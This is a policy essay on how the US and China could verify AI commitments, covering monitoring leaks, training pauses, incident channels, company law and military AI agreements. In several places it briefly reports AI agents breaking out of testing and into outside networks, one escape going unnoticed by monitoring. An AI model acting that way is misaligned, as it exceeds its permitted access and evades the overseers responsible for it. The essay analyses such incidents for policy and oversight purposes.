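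Opinions differ on how close AI is to filterability. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that cryptographers already know how to run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to someone who never sees the data. It concludes that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Daley is more cautious. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is still "conjecture" whether a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

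Daley's caution seems justified, because even a perfectly filtered answer reveals something. Suppose a data centre reports each week, yes or no, whether it did any large-scale training. One answer would reveal almost nothing, but a year of answers would show when each large run began and ended, and a rival could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements. Daley therefore wants designers to test what leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly and combine the answers with other sources, and to limit how long anyone may keep the data. Such tests could make monitoring safer, but they couldn't control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere, and they would slow the feedback loop he describes between fear of spying and demands for access but not stop it.

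### A joint technical body

Somebody has to choose the tests, maintain the equipment and decide what an odd reading means. Daley's scheme gives this job to a technical secretariat run by both governments, which would be unusual for two states. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms that involved only two states, the states inspected each other directly. Bodies set up by a treaty, or outside organisations, were common only in agreements among many states.

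A joint body can't prove anything by itself, but both sides are more likely to believe a result that their own specialists helped produce. The specialists would also learn a lot, and each government would worry that some of the other side's specialists worked for an intelligence service. A state that wanted to cheat could show the body its declared sites and keep it away from any others.

Staffing would be difficult too. AMC Insights reports that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years of service, so it keeps losing experienced people.

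The best precedent for starting before there is a deal is the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976. Its members developed ways of detecting nuclear tests with seismometers and tried them out together while their governments still disagreed about whether to ban the tests. The monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used many of their ideas. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but adds that the group worked within existing arms control institutions.

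But the group took two decades. That pace worked for seismologists because an underground explosion shook the ground in 1996 much as it had in 1976, so an instrument that worked in an early trial was still useful later. The basic design of today's language models dates from 2017, so an AI group that had started work 20 years ago would have spent its first decade on the wrong technology.

Daley recommends short cycles that the participants can revise, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. The exercises would test what each monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Six months per cycle seems about right, since AI systems have gone from failing a test to nearly mastering it in little more than a year.

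The two governments would also have to send the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander say that at the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. The Asia Society's account describes the participants as generalists and does not say the Americans had much more expertise. Both accounts suggest that a joint exercise should begin with engineers who have a specific test to run, which would leave less room for debate about export controls.

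### Can a pause work like a limit on exercises?

An AI measure modelled on the Stockholm limits on large exercises would restrict when a company trains a model or how soon it uses one, but would still let the company build it.

Anthropic has offered two examples, although it aimed them at its own risks and at American lawmakers rather than at Beijing. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced both on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. First, the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the delay runs from November to January, lasts at least six weeks and will continue if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Second, for 14 days after training any model that advances the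 frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment and says it may grow longer.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months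 and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

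These delays are short, but a constraint measure that barely slows anything down can still be useful to a rival if it gives warning. If Anthropic told the US government on the day it finished a model, and the US government told China's, the 14-day wait would give both governments two weeks to ask questions before the model began to help build its successor. Without such a notice, a foreign government wouldn't know that the two weeks had started. Nor would it have known when the training delay began, since Anthropic announced that delay on the last day of November, presumably after the original start date.

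A foreign government could confirm very little of what Anthropic said.

| Anthropic's commitment | What Beijing could check | Why the check is weak |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining of the next models before January | Whether data centres are drawing power | The same chips can stay busy with other work |
| No use of a new model for AI research for 14 days | Almost nothing | The company decides when training has ended and which models count |
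| No general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Whether the public can buy a new model | Staff or selected customers could still use one |

Even people who follow Anthropic closely couldn't verify the first commitment. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether it might be "safety-washing". The company could have just finished pretraining some models and been moving on to the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible at an American company that many journalists watch, but Beijing couldn't count on it, and Washington could count on it even less if a Chinese company announced the same thing.

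The 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that AI research is harder to detect than the activities past agreements restricted, because it leaves little physical trace beyond its chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests reading published research, as nuclear inspectors do, and issuing international search warrants. But a company wouldn't publish a breach of its own 14-day rule, and a warrant would probably arrive after the 14 days were over.

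People inside the company would see much more. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. They could see training schedules and which models researchers were using, which makes them AI's closest equivalent to observers at an exercise. But neither government is likely to let the other's citizens serve as evaluators. Beijing would have to trust evaluators whom Anthropic had let in, and who might not be free to tell a foreign government what they saw.

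States could choose a limit that is easier to see, such as switching off a whole data centre for an agreed period. Satellite images can show whether cooling fans are turning, as Epoch AI found at Horinger. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 32,000 H100s idle for six weeks would cost about $65 million. A leading company could afford that, but the shutdown would prove only that one site was idle, and the company could train the model elsewhere.

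A limit on hacking tests might be more useful. After the incidents of July 2026, the United States and China could agree that companies will run such tests only on networks with no internet connection. Neither government could observe whether the other's companies complied, but a test that broke into an outside network would sometimes leave evidence in the victim's records. This check would also miss some violations, since two of the first three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

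## Can a government commit companies it does not own?

The United States could promise China that American companies will run hacking tests only on isolated networks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would have to keep the promise. It means little unless the American government meets five conditions:

1. It knows the relevant facts, such as which companies run these tests and how.
2. It has the legal power to make a company report those facts or change what it does.
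3. It may share the facts with a rival state.
4. It can punish a company that lies or refuses.
5. It can bind the governments that come after it.

A defence ministry that announces an army exercise knows the facts, commands the troops and can dismiss a general who disobeys. It can't be sure what the next government will do, but that is true of any promise a government makes. In 2020, for example, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, under which 34 states let each other photograph their territory from the air.

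With a private company, a government has to get most of these powers from a law. Two arms control agreements show how.

### How treaties reach private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 binds states, but private companies make most of the industrial chemicals it covers. The convention therefore requires each state to make its ban a criminal law for everyone on its territory, and to name a national authority for dealing with the other members. Take a firm that makes 250 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now an ingredient in plastics. In the United States, the process runs roughly like this:

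1. The firm makes more than 30 tonnes, so it has to send the Commerce Department a declaration every year. It gives its output only as a range, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes.
2. The American government forwards the data to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Other member states, including China, have a right to see it.
3. Because the plant makes more than 200 tonnes, the OPCW may choose it for an inspection, with five days' notice.
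4. Inspectors spend up to 24 hours checking that the plant matches its declaration and makes nothing banned.
5. If the firm refuses to let them in, American officials can ask a judge for a warrant.

The convention also limits how often inspectors come. Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections of this kind plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 sites would therefore receive at most eight. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year worldwide.

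To protect trade secrets, OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The American law implementing the convention also exempts company data from freedom-of-information requests and lets a firm sue the US government for harm an inspector causes. Less helpfully, the law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Any other government could copy those exceptions.

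More than 140 states now apply the Additional Protocol, a 1997 addition to the agreements under which the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. It covers firms that may never handle nuclear material, such as makers of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many sites on 24 hours' notice, but the state can arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment that would reveal a commercial secret.

The protocol also covers research that a government doesn't control. A state must declare nuclear fuel research that it funds, authorises or directs, but for private research on the most sensitive techniques, such as uranium enrichment, it need only "make every reasonable effort" to provide the information. This wording would suit AI quite well because it doesn't require a government to promise information it may not have, although a lazy or dishonest government could use it to excuse an incomplete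 declaration.

States have made promises about privately owned industries, but private ownership has made them slow to deliver. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and American companies sent their first declarations only in 2000. For about three years, the country was bound to supply industrial data that it had no working system to collect. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998, and it did not enter into force until 2009.

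The chemical industry also had a reason to cooperate. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. American producers would have lost export sales if the Senate had rejected it, and their trade association lobbied for ratification. AI companies have no comparable reason to want their government to report on them to China.

### What the American government has to work with

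| Instrument | What it gives the federal government | Can a company refuse? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Early access to some models | Formally, yes | A new order |
| Export controls | Power to cut off foreigners' access to a model | No | The Commerce Department or a court |
| Testing agreements with CAISI, the federal AI testing centre | Test results | Yes | Either side stops cooperating |
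| White House accord of September 2026 | A pledge of audits and internal controls | Formally, yes | A company drops out |
| State laws | Incident reports and risk summaries, if the states share them | No | Congress overrides them |

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

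The 30 days come before a release, so the government might not see a model that a company keeps for its own staff. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The test for which models qualify also covers only hacking, so it might miss a model that is dangerous in another way.

The order required officials to design a framework with the details. They finished it around the start of August but didn't publish it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that the White House would show it only to the companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The framework covers closed models but exempts open-weight ones, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported.

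Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, went to court to obtain the framework's text, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the government disclosed about them, including that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

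A secret framework can still help Washington learn about new models, and American diplomats could describe it to Beijing in private. But Chinese officials could not check the description against the text, and neither could American journalists or judges, who might otherwise point out a false one.

State laws are firmer because companies can't opt out of them, but they may not last. Pillsbury (2026), an American law firm, notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law. According to 高, OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace the states' rules, while Anthropic opposes overriding them unless Congress passes something equally strong. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, the federal government would know less than it does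 now. California can't make up for that by negotiating its own agreement with Beijing, because the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent.

### Stopping a model is easier than getting the facts

The American government showed in June that it can act quickly against an AI company. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to the EIN Presswire press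 release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials reportedly approved each partner individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the system is voluntary in name only, because in practice a company can't refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The government also has leverage as a customer, which the Pentagon used when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude.

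So Washington could probably keep a promise to hold back a particular model, but it is less able to promise information. An export control can stop a model from reaching foreigners, but it doesn't oblige a company to report what its agents have done. The June order is also a poor precedent for reassuring China, since its purpose was to keep foreigners out. The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so a rival would also struggle to predict when Washington might issue another.

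Anthropic said afterwards that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts". Companies have an interest in predictable rules, but so does a foreign government trying to judge how reliable an American promise is.

### Passing a company's facts to a rival

American law makes it risky for officials to share what companies tell them. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and loses the job. The June order also promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. Unless the unpublished framework makes an exception, the US government may be least free to share the facts it learns from developers.

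Trade secret law restricts some measures more than others. Officials could probably tell another state that the agents in its hospital network came from an OpenAI test without breaking the law, since that is hardly a trade secret. The start date of a company's next large training run is much more likely to be one. Test results that show how to break into a network raise a further problem, because the government might have classified them.

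In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to a regulator, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but it owed nothing for data that the company had submitted knowing the government might disclose it. To reduce the risk of owing compensation, a law for AI should therefore specify in advance which facts may go to a foreign government. Adding China as a recipient later would be much harder.

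The First Amendment, which protects companies from some kinds of forced speech, is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial questions. A duty to tell a regulator the time of an incident, the network addresses involved or the number of chips at a site looks fairly safe. A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge, but a rival mostly needs facts rather than opinions.

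### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026, four days after the White House announced the incident channel with China, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, keep the models from breaking into other systems, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the results. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

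The accord became more specific in December. Each company is to hire its auditor and set up a safety monitoring team by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary.

Public dates make it obvious when a company misses one. But the government task force behind them is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which may make the audits less convincing to the Chinese government.

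California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a leading developer would barely notice. A lawsuit like the one the state brought against OpenAI in November could cost a company much more, but a court may take years to decide it.

The weakest point of the American system is what happens after an election. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large training runs and safety test results to the government, as a confidence-building measure would need. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2026). The next president could revoke the June 2026 order just as quickly. An act of Congress is harder to undo, but Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has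 called agreement there "elusive".

### Has Washington bound its own firms?

The August Yuyuantantian post told Washington to bind its own companies first. As quoted by the Center for American Progress, it asks whether the United States should not investigate those companies, disclose how their "identification mechanisms" work, and have third parties audit them.

By December, the United States had met some of this demand. California had sued OpenAI, and audits were planned, although a company could still back out until the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028. The identification mechanisms seem to be how companies such as Anthropic work out who their users are, and neither the June order nor the September accord appears to require companies to publish them. The refusal to release the federal framework came after the think tank had described the demand as mostly met, and it weakened the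 think tank's case.

The demand may be partly a bargaining tactic, but it is sensible. If the American government can't make its companies follow a rule, it can't credibly promise China that they will. However, the Center for American Progress points out that Chinese models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do, because the framework exempts open-weight models.

### China has more power and less credibility

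The Chinese government can give companies orders much more easily. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies whose public services could influence opinion to complete a security assessment and then register those services with the Cyberspace Administration. The agency had registered 346 of them by the end of March 2025.

Beijing learns less from the filings than one might expect. The assessments focus on a model's outputs, and political content comes first on the official list of risks, so a model that is very good at breaking into power grids might still pass. Like the American framework, the rules also don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

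Beijing can make up for this with informal pressure. Large companies have Communist Party committees, and some have sold state investors small stakes that carry special rights. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support intelligence work. AI executives in China would also keep in mind that in November 2020 regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

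Even so, Chinese companies don't always tell the government what it wants to know. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that runs on a huge number of servers. The company told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, but did not promptly tell China's industry ministry, which under new rules was supposed to hear of such flaws within two days. The ministry responded by suspending a partnership with Alibaba for six months. The same rules forbid giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so a Chinese company couldn't simply warn a foreign government that its AI had found one.

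China has no elections that might overturn a promise, though its policies can still change abruptly. Its bigger problem is showing that it has kept a promise. When American officials withheld the framework, a lawsuit at least made them list what they were withholding. When OpenAI's agents escaped, a victim, several newspapers and a state attorney general all had reasons to find out more. A Chinese nonprofit would have little hope of forcing the Cyberspace Administration to produce a similar list. The US government would have to rely on the Chinese government's word and American spies to know whether a Chinese company had obeyed.

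### The EU has the law but not the companies

On paper, the European Union comes closest to having the legal powers to commit companies it does not own. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, ask for access to source code, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Its power to fine developers dates from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

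The act even lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have agreed on adequate protection for it. Neither the June order nor the California law has a similar provision for foreign governments. The act's wording suits friendly regulators better than military rivals, but it shows that a legislature can write such a rule without much trouble.

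Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, which limits the EU's power over them. It can make them answer questions about models they sell in Europe, but it has much less power over a model that a company uses only inside its San Francisco laboratory. The act also excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes, which member states remain responsible for. The Commission could confirm what an American company had reported about a civilian model, which might be useful to China, but it could not speak for any country's military.

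### Companies as participants

AI companies can carry out some confidence-building measures themselves, without a government acting on their behalf. In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on such measures with people from companies, government, universities and civil society. The resulting report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), lists hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (published descriptions of what a model can do and how it was tested), watermarks that mark AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared tests and datasets. It concludes that either AI companies or governments could carry these out, because most developers are private.

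A company can easily take some of these measures alone. Chinese officials can read an American system card, and a company can publish a harmless test without a treaty. Shoker and colleagues add that research on safety is largely separate from research on performance, so companies can publish their safety research without helping competitors much with performance. This is less true of hacking, since a good test of whether a model can attack a network also gives developers a lot of information about how to train one that can.

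Other measures need a government. A company can't tell a foreign ministry that no American agency ordered an attack, because it doesn't know. An engineer would also want a lawyer's advice on export controls before calling Beijing to explain an accident in detail. The workshop report has no named author from a Chinese institution, so it is a list of what Western experts thought might work.

Companies could instead join the official talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the US government to work closely with developers in its dialogue with China, partly so that officials don't give away secrets by accident. He would let the two sides discuss how to organise tests, but not how to make a model reveal sensitive data or what specialised biological knowledge developers have fed into it. He also warns that companies have interests of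 their own. An OpenAI representative explaining an accident at the company, for example, would be well informed but not neutral.

Before the September talks, Washington floated a looser idea, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress: American and Chinese AI companies would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. American companies sometimes make pledges abroad without their government. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles that a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). But sending technical data to a competitor in Hangzhou would be a much bigger commitment than signing general principles in Britain.

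### The antitrust problem

Cooperation between companies can also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

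Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of a secret deal, so the suit may well fail. It could still make company lawyers wary of any joint limit. Among confidence-building measures, the legal risk falls mainly on shared constraints, such as a common waiting period before companies use new models for research. Accident reporting carries less risk, because a company that reports its own accident to its own government isn't agreeing on anything with a competitor.

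A legal order protects companies from antitrust claims much better than a voluntary pledge does. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, the Chinese government told the courts that its law had required the companies to coordinate. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a judgment of about $147 million against them, largely out of respect for that law. The US Defense Production Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it this way in 2020 for medical supplies. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover a slowdown in AI, but the government might be able to test this without new legislation.

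### Is private ownership the main obstacle?

There is a good case that AI companies are harder for a government to commit than chemical firms were. In nearly every measure that states might want, the company learns the facts first, and in the United States it can often choose whether to share them. Chemical firms had the same choice until a law removed it. But chemical plants changed little during the years Congress spent on that law, whereas AI companies may release several generations of models in the same time. AI companies are also rich and politically well connected, and each wants a different law. Google, according to 高, prefers to have voluntary audits checked by an independent body with industry backing and federal supervision.

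State ownership makes it easier for a government to keep a promise of openness, but perhaps also makes the government less likely to promise it. If the American government owned OpenAI, officials would hear about accidents sooner and could order a halt without worrying about antitrust. They would probably also classify most of what they knew. Anthropic publishes its compute allocation and lets METR criticise its risk reports, partly because customers, investors and employees care about such things. It is hard to imagine a weapons laboratory doing the same. Russia owns its biological defence sites and still leaves them out of its declarations.

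Legislation is therefore the more convincing answer for most measures. Governments already know how to write laws under which they collect information from private firms, protect secrets, and share limited data with other states, including hostile ones. The difficulty is getting such a law through Congress before the technology moves on. A law would also not help with facts the company itself has missed, such as an escape its monitoring didn't catch.

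An American law for the incident channel could be short. It would name one federal office to receive reports, list the facts that office may send to China, protect companies that report honestly, and fine those that don't a share of their turnover. Technical staff could update the definitions but could not add to the list of facts without notice.

Until Congress acts, Washington could ask the few leading developers for written consent to pass on a fixed set of facts after an incident: whose model was involved, when the incident began, which network addresses the model used and whether the incident is over. Consent would remove most of the trade secret problem. Five of the developers already have testing agreements with CAISI, so the government could add the consent to those agreements.

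## Do agreements on military AI reach general-purpose models?

A government commands its own army, so promising how that army will use AI avoids the hardest part of making commitments on behalf of a private company. States have made several such promises since 2023. The diplomats who drafted them were mostly thinking of weapons and purpose-built military software, but armed forces now also use versions of the general-purpose models that companies sell to other customers.

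### What states have agreed

None of the texts below is a treaty. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | What it covers | Who backed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | How armed forces develop, test and use AI | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States | China, Russia, India |
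| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | A general call for responsible use | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Human involvement, risk assessment, nuclear decisions | 61 states, including the United States | China |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Bilateral |
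| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | How international law applies to military AI | 159 states, including the United States and China | Russia and North Korea voted against; five abstained |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | The United States and China, by the American account | Bilateral |

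China backed the first REAIM text but not the second, and neither China nor the United States backed the third. The General Assembly votes on separate resolutions about autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states supported one, but the United States voted against the next one in late 2025.

The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes how China responded with its own proposal in October 2023. Under the declaration's ten measures, states should, among other things, give each military AI capability "explicit, well-defined uses", test it throughout its life, train the people who use it, let their own defence staff audit its methods and data sources, and be able to switch it off. The United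 States interprets "military AI capability" broadly enough to include payroll and intelligence software as well as weapons.

In Lima, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. It applies to general-purpose models more clearly than anything else in the table because it excludes all machines from a specific decision, regardless of who built them. But it doesn't mention advice, so a president could still decide to launch because a model had wrongly summarised the warning data. The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which would have covered that summary. The United States dropped the passage from the final version that November.

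### The Shenzhen understanding

The day after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone deciding to fire at a single truck, but the other two probably would not, because the strike is too small to count as major.

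"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used. An officer who approves 600 targets in an eight-hour shift is involved in every decision, but has an average of 48 seconds for each.

The two governments do not appear to have published an agreed text, and China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's wording, though Xi did publicly call for AI to stay under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A detailed text may take some time, since Trump rejected global AI regulation at about the same time (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

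Vague promises can still have some effect. In their 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that officials can cite a public commitment when pressing for more caution inside their own ministry. They warn that a state will damage its credibility if it makes a statement plainly at odds with what it does. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen understanding. That is easier to believe of a rule both armies would mostly follow anyway than of one that would put them at a disadvantage in a war.

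### Incidents at Sea, and a version for machines

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for both navies. Ships had to keep well clear of each other and couldn't manoeuvre through the other side's formations. Crews couldn't aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. They had to use agreed signals and normally give three to five days' warning of activities that could endanger shipping. The navies also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Neither had to disclose how many ships it had or what they carried.

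Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model, mainly for drones in the air and at sea. States would agree on how autonomous craft should behave near foreign forces, notify each other of some deployments in disputed areas, and set up a military channel for questions, perhaps with a hotline. Craft could use lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are.

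They also draw on maritime prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime. A captain at sea was out of touch with his government for long periods, so other countries needed some idea of what he would do without orders. An autonomous drone poses a similar problem.

In their view, the best rules are ones that a state would harm itself by breaking. A government could announce that its drones will never fire first but will always fire back. If every government did the same, no state would gain by shooting at a drone unless it wanted a fight. Such a rule works only if other states believe it will be followed, and if following it doesn't put the craft at a serious disadvantage. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and navies stopped following it.

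Rules of conduct transfer to AI better than inventories do because, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, outsiders can see what a drone does even though they can't see its code. An accurate inventory of military AI would need facts that only a supplier has, and would be out of date within months, but a software update doesn't change the meaning of a rule against crossing a formation. It also matters less that military code is hard to distinguish from civilian code, since applying the rule doesn't require telling them apart.

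One of their arguments for fixed rules is weaker now than in 2021, when they wrote that even the most advanced AI could not follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Today's general-purpose models follow such instructions far better. It is unclear whether one would do so reliably with a hostile destroyer 300 metres away, and the destroyer's captain would still want to know how it would behave.

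The US-China record is less encouraging than the US-Soviet one. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents at sea and in the air continued. Conduct rules make violations visible, but a government that wants to intimidate its neighbour may be glad to have its violations seen.

A bigger limit for general-purpose models is that other states can't see most of their military use. If a model helps a headquarters choose targets, the other side sees an ordinary air strike. If a model breaks into a network, the victim may not know whose model it was, because software agents don't carry national markings as warships do.

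### Following one model into the armed forces

Companies usually hand over models to militaries without public disclosure. Anthropic's Claude is an exception, because a lawsuit made much of the arrangement public. The following account comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before use with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. An installed model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what military users ask it. Contractors also build Claude into their own products for the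 government.

| Stage | Civilian rules | Military agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains a model | California's SB 53; the EU AI Act if the company sells the model in Europe | They ask nothing of a company |
| It sells the model to the public | The same | They apply only if armed forces use it |
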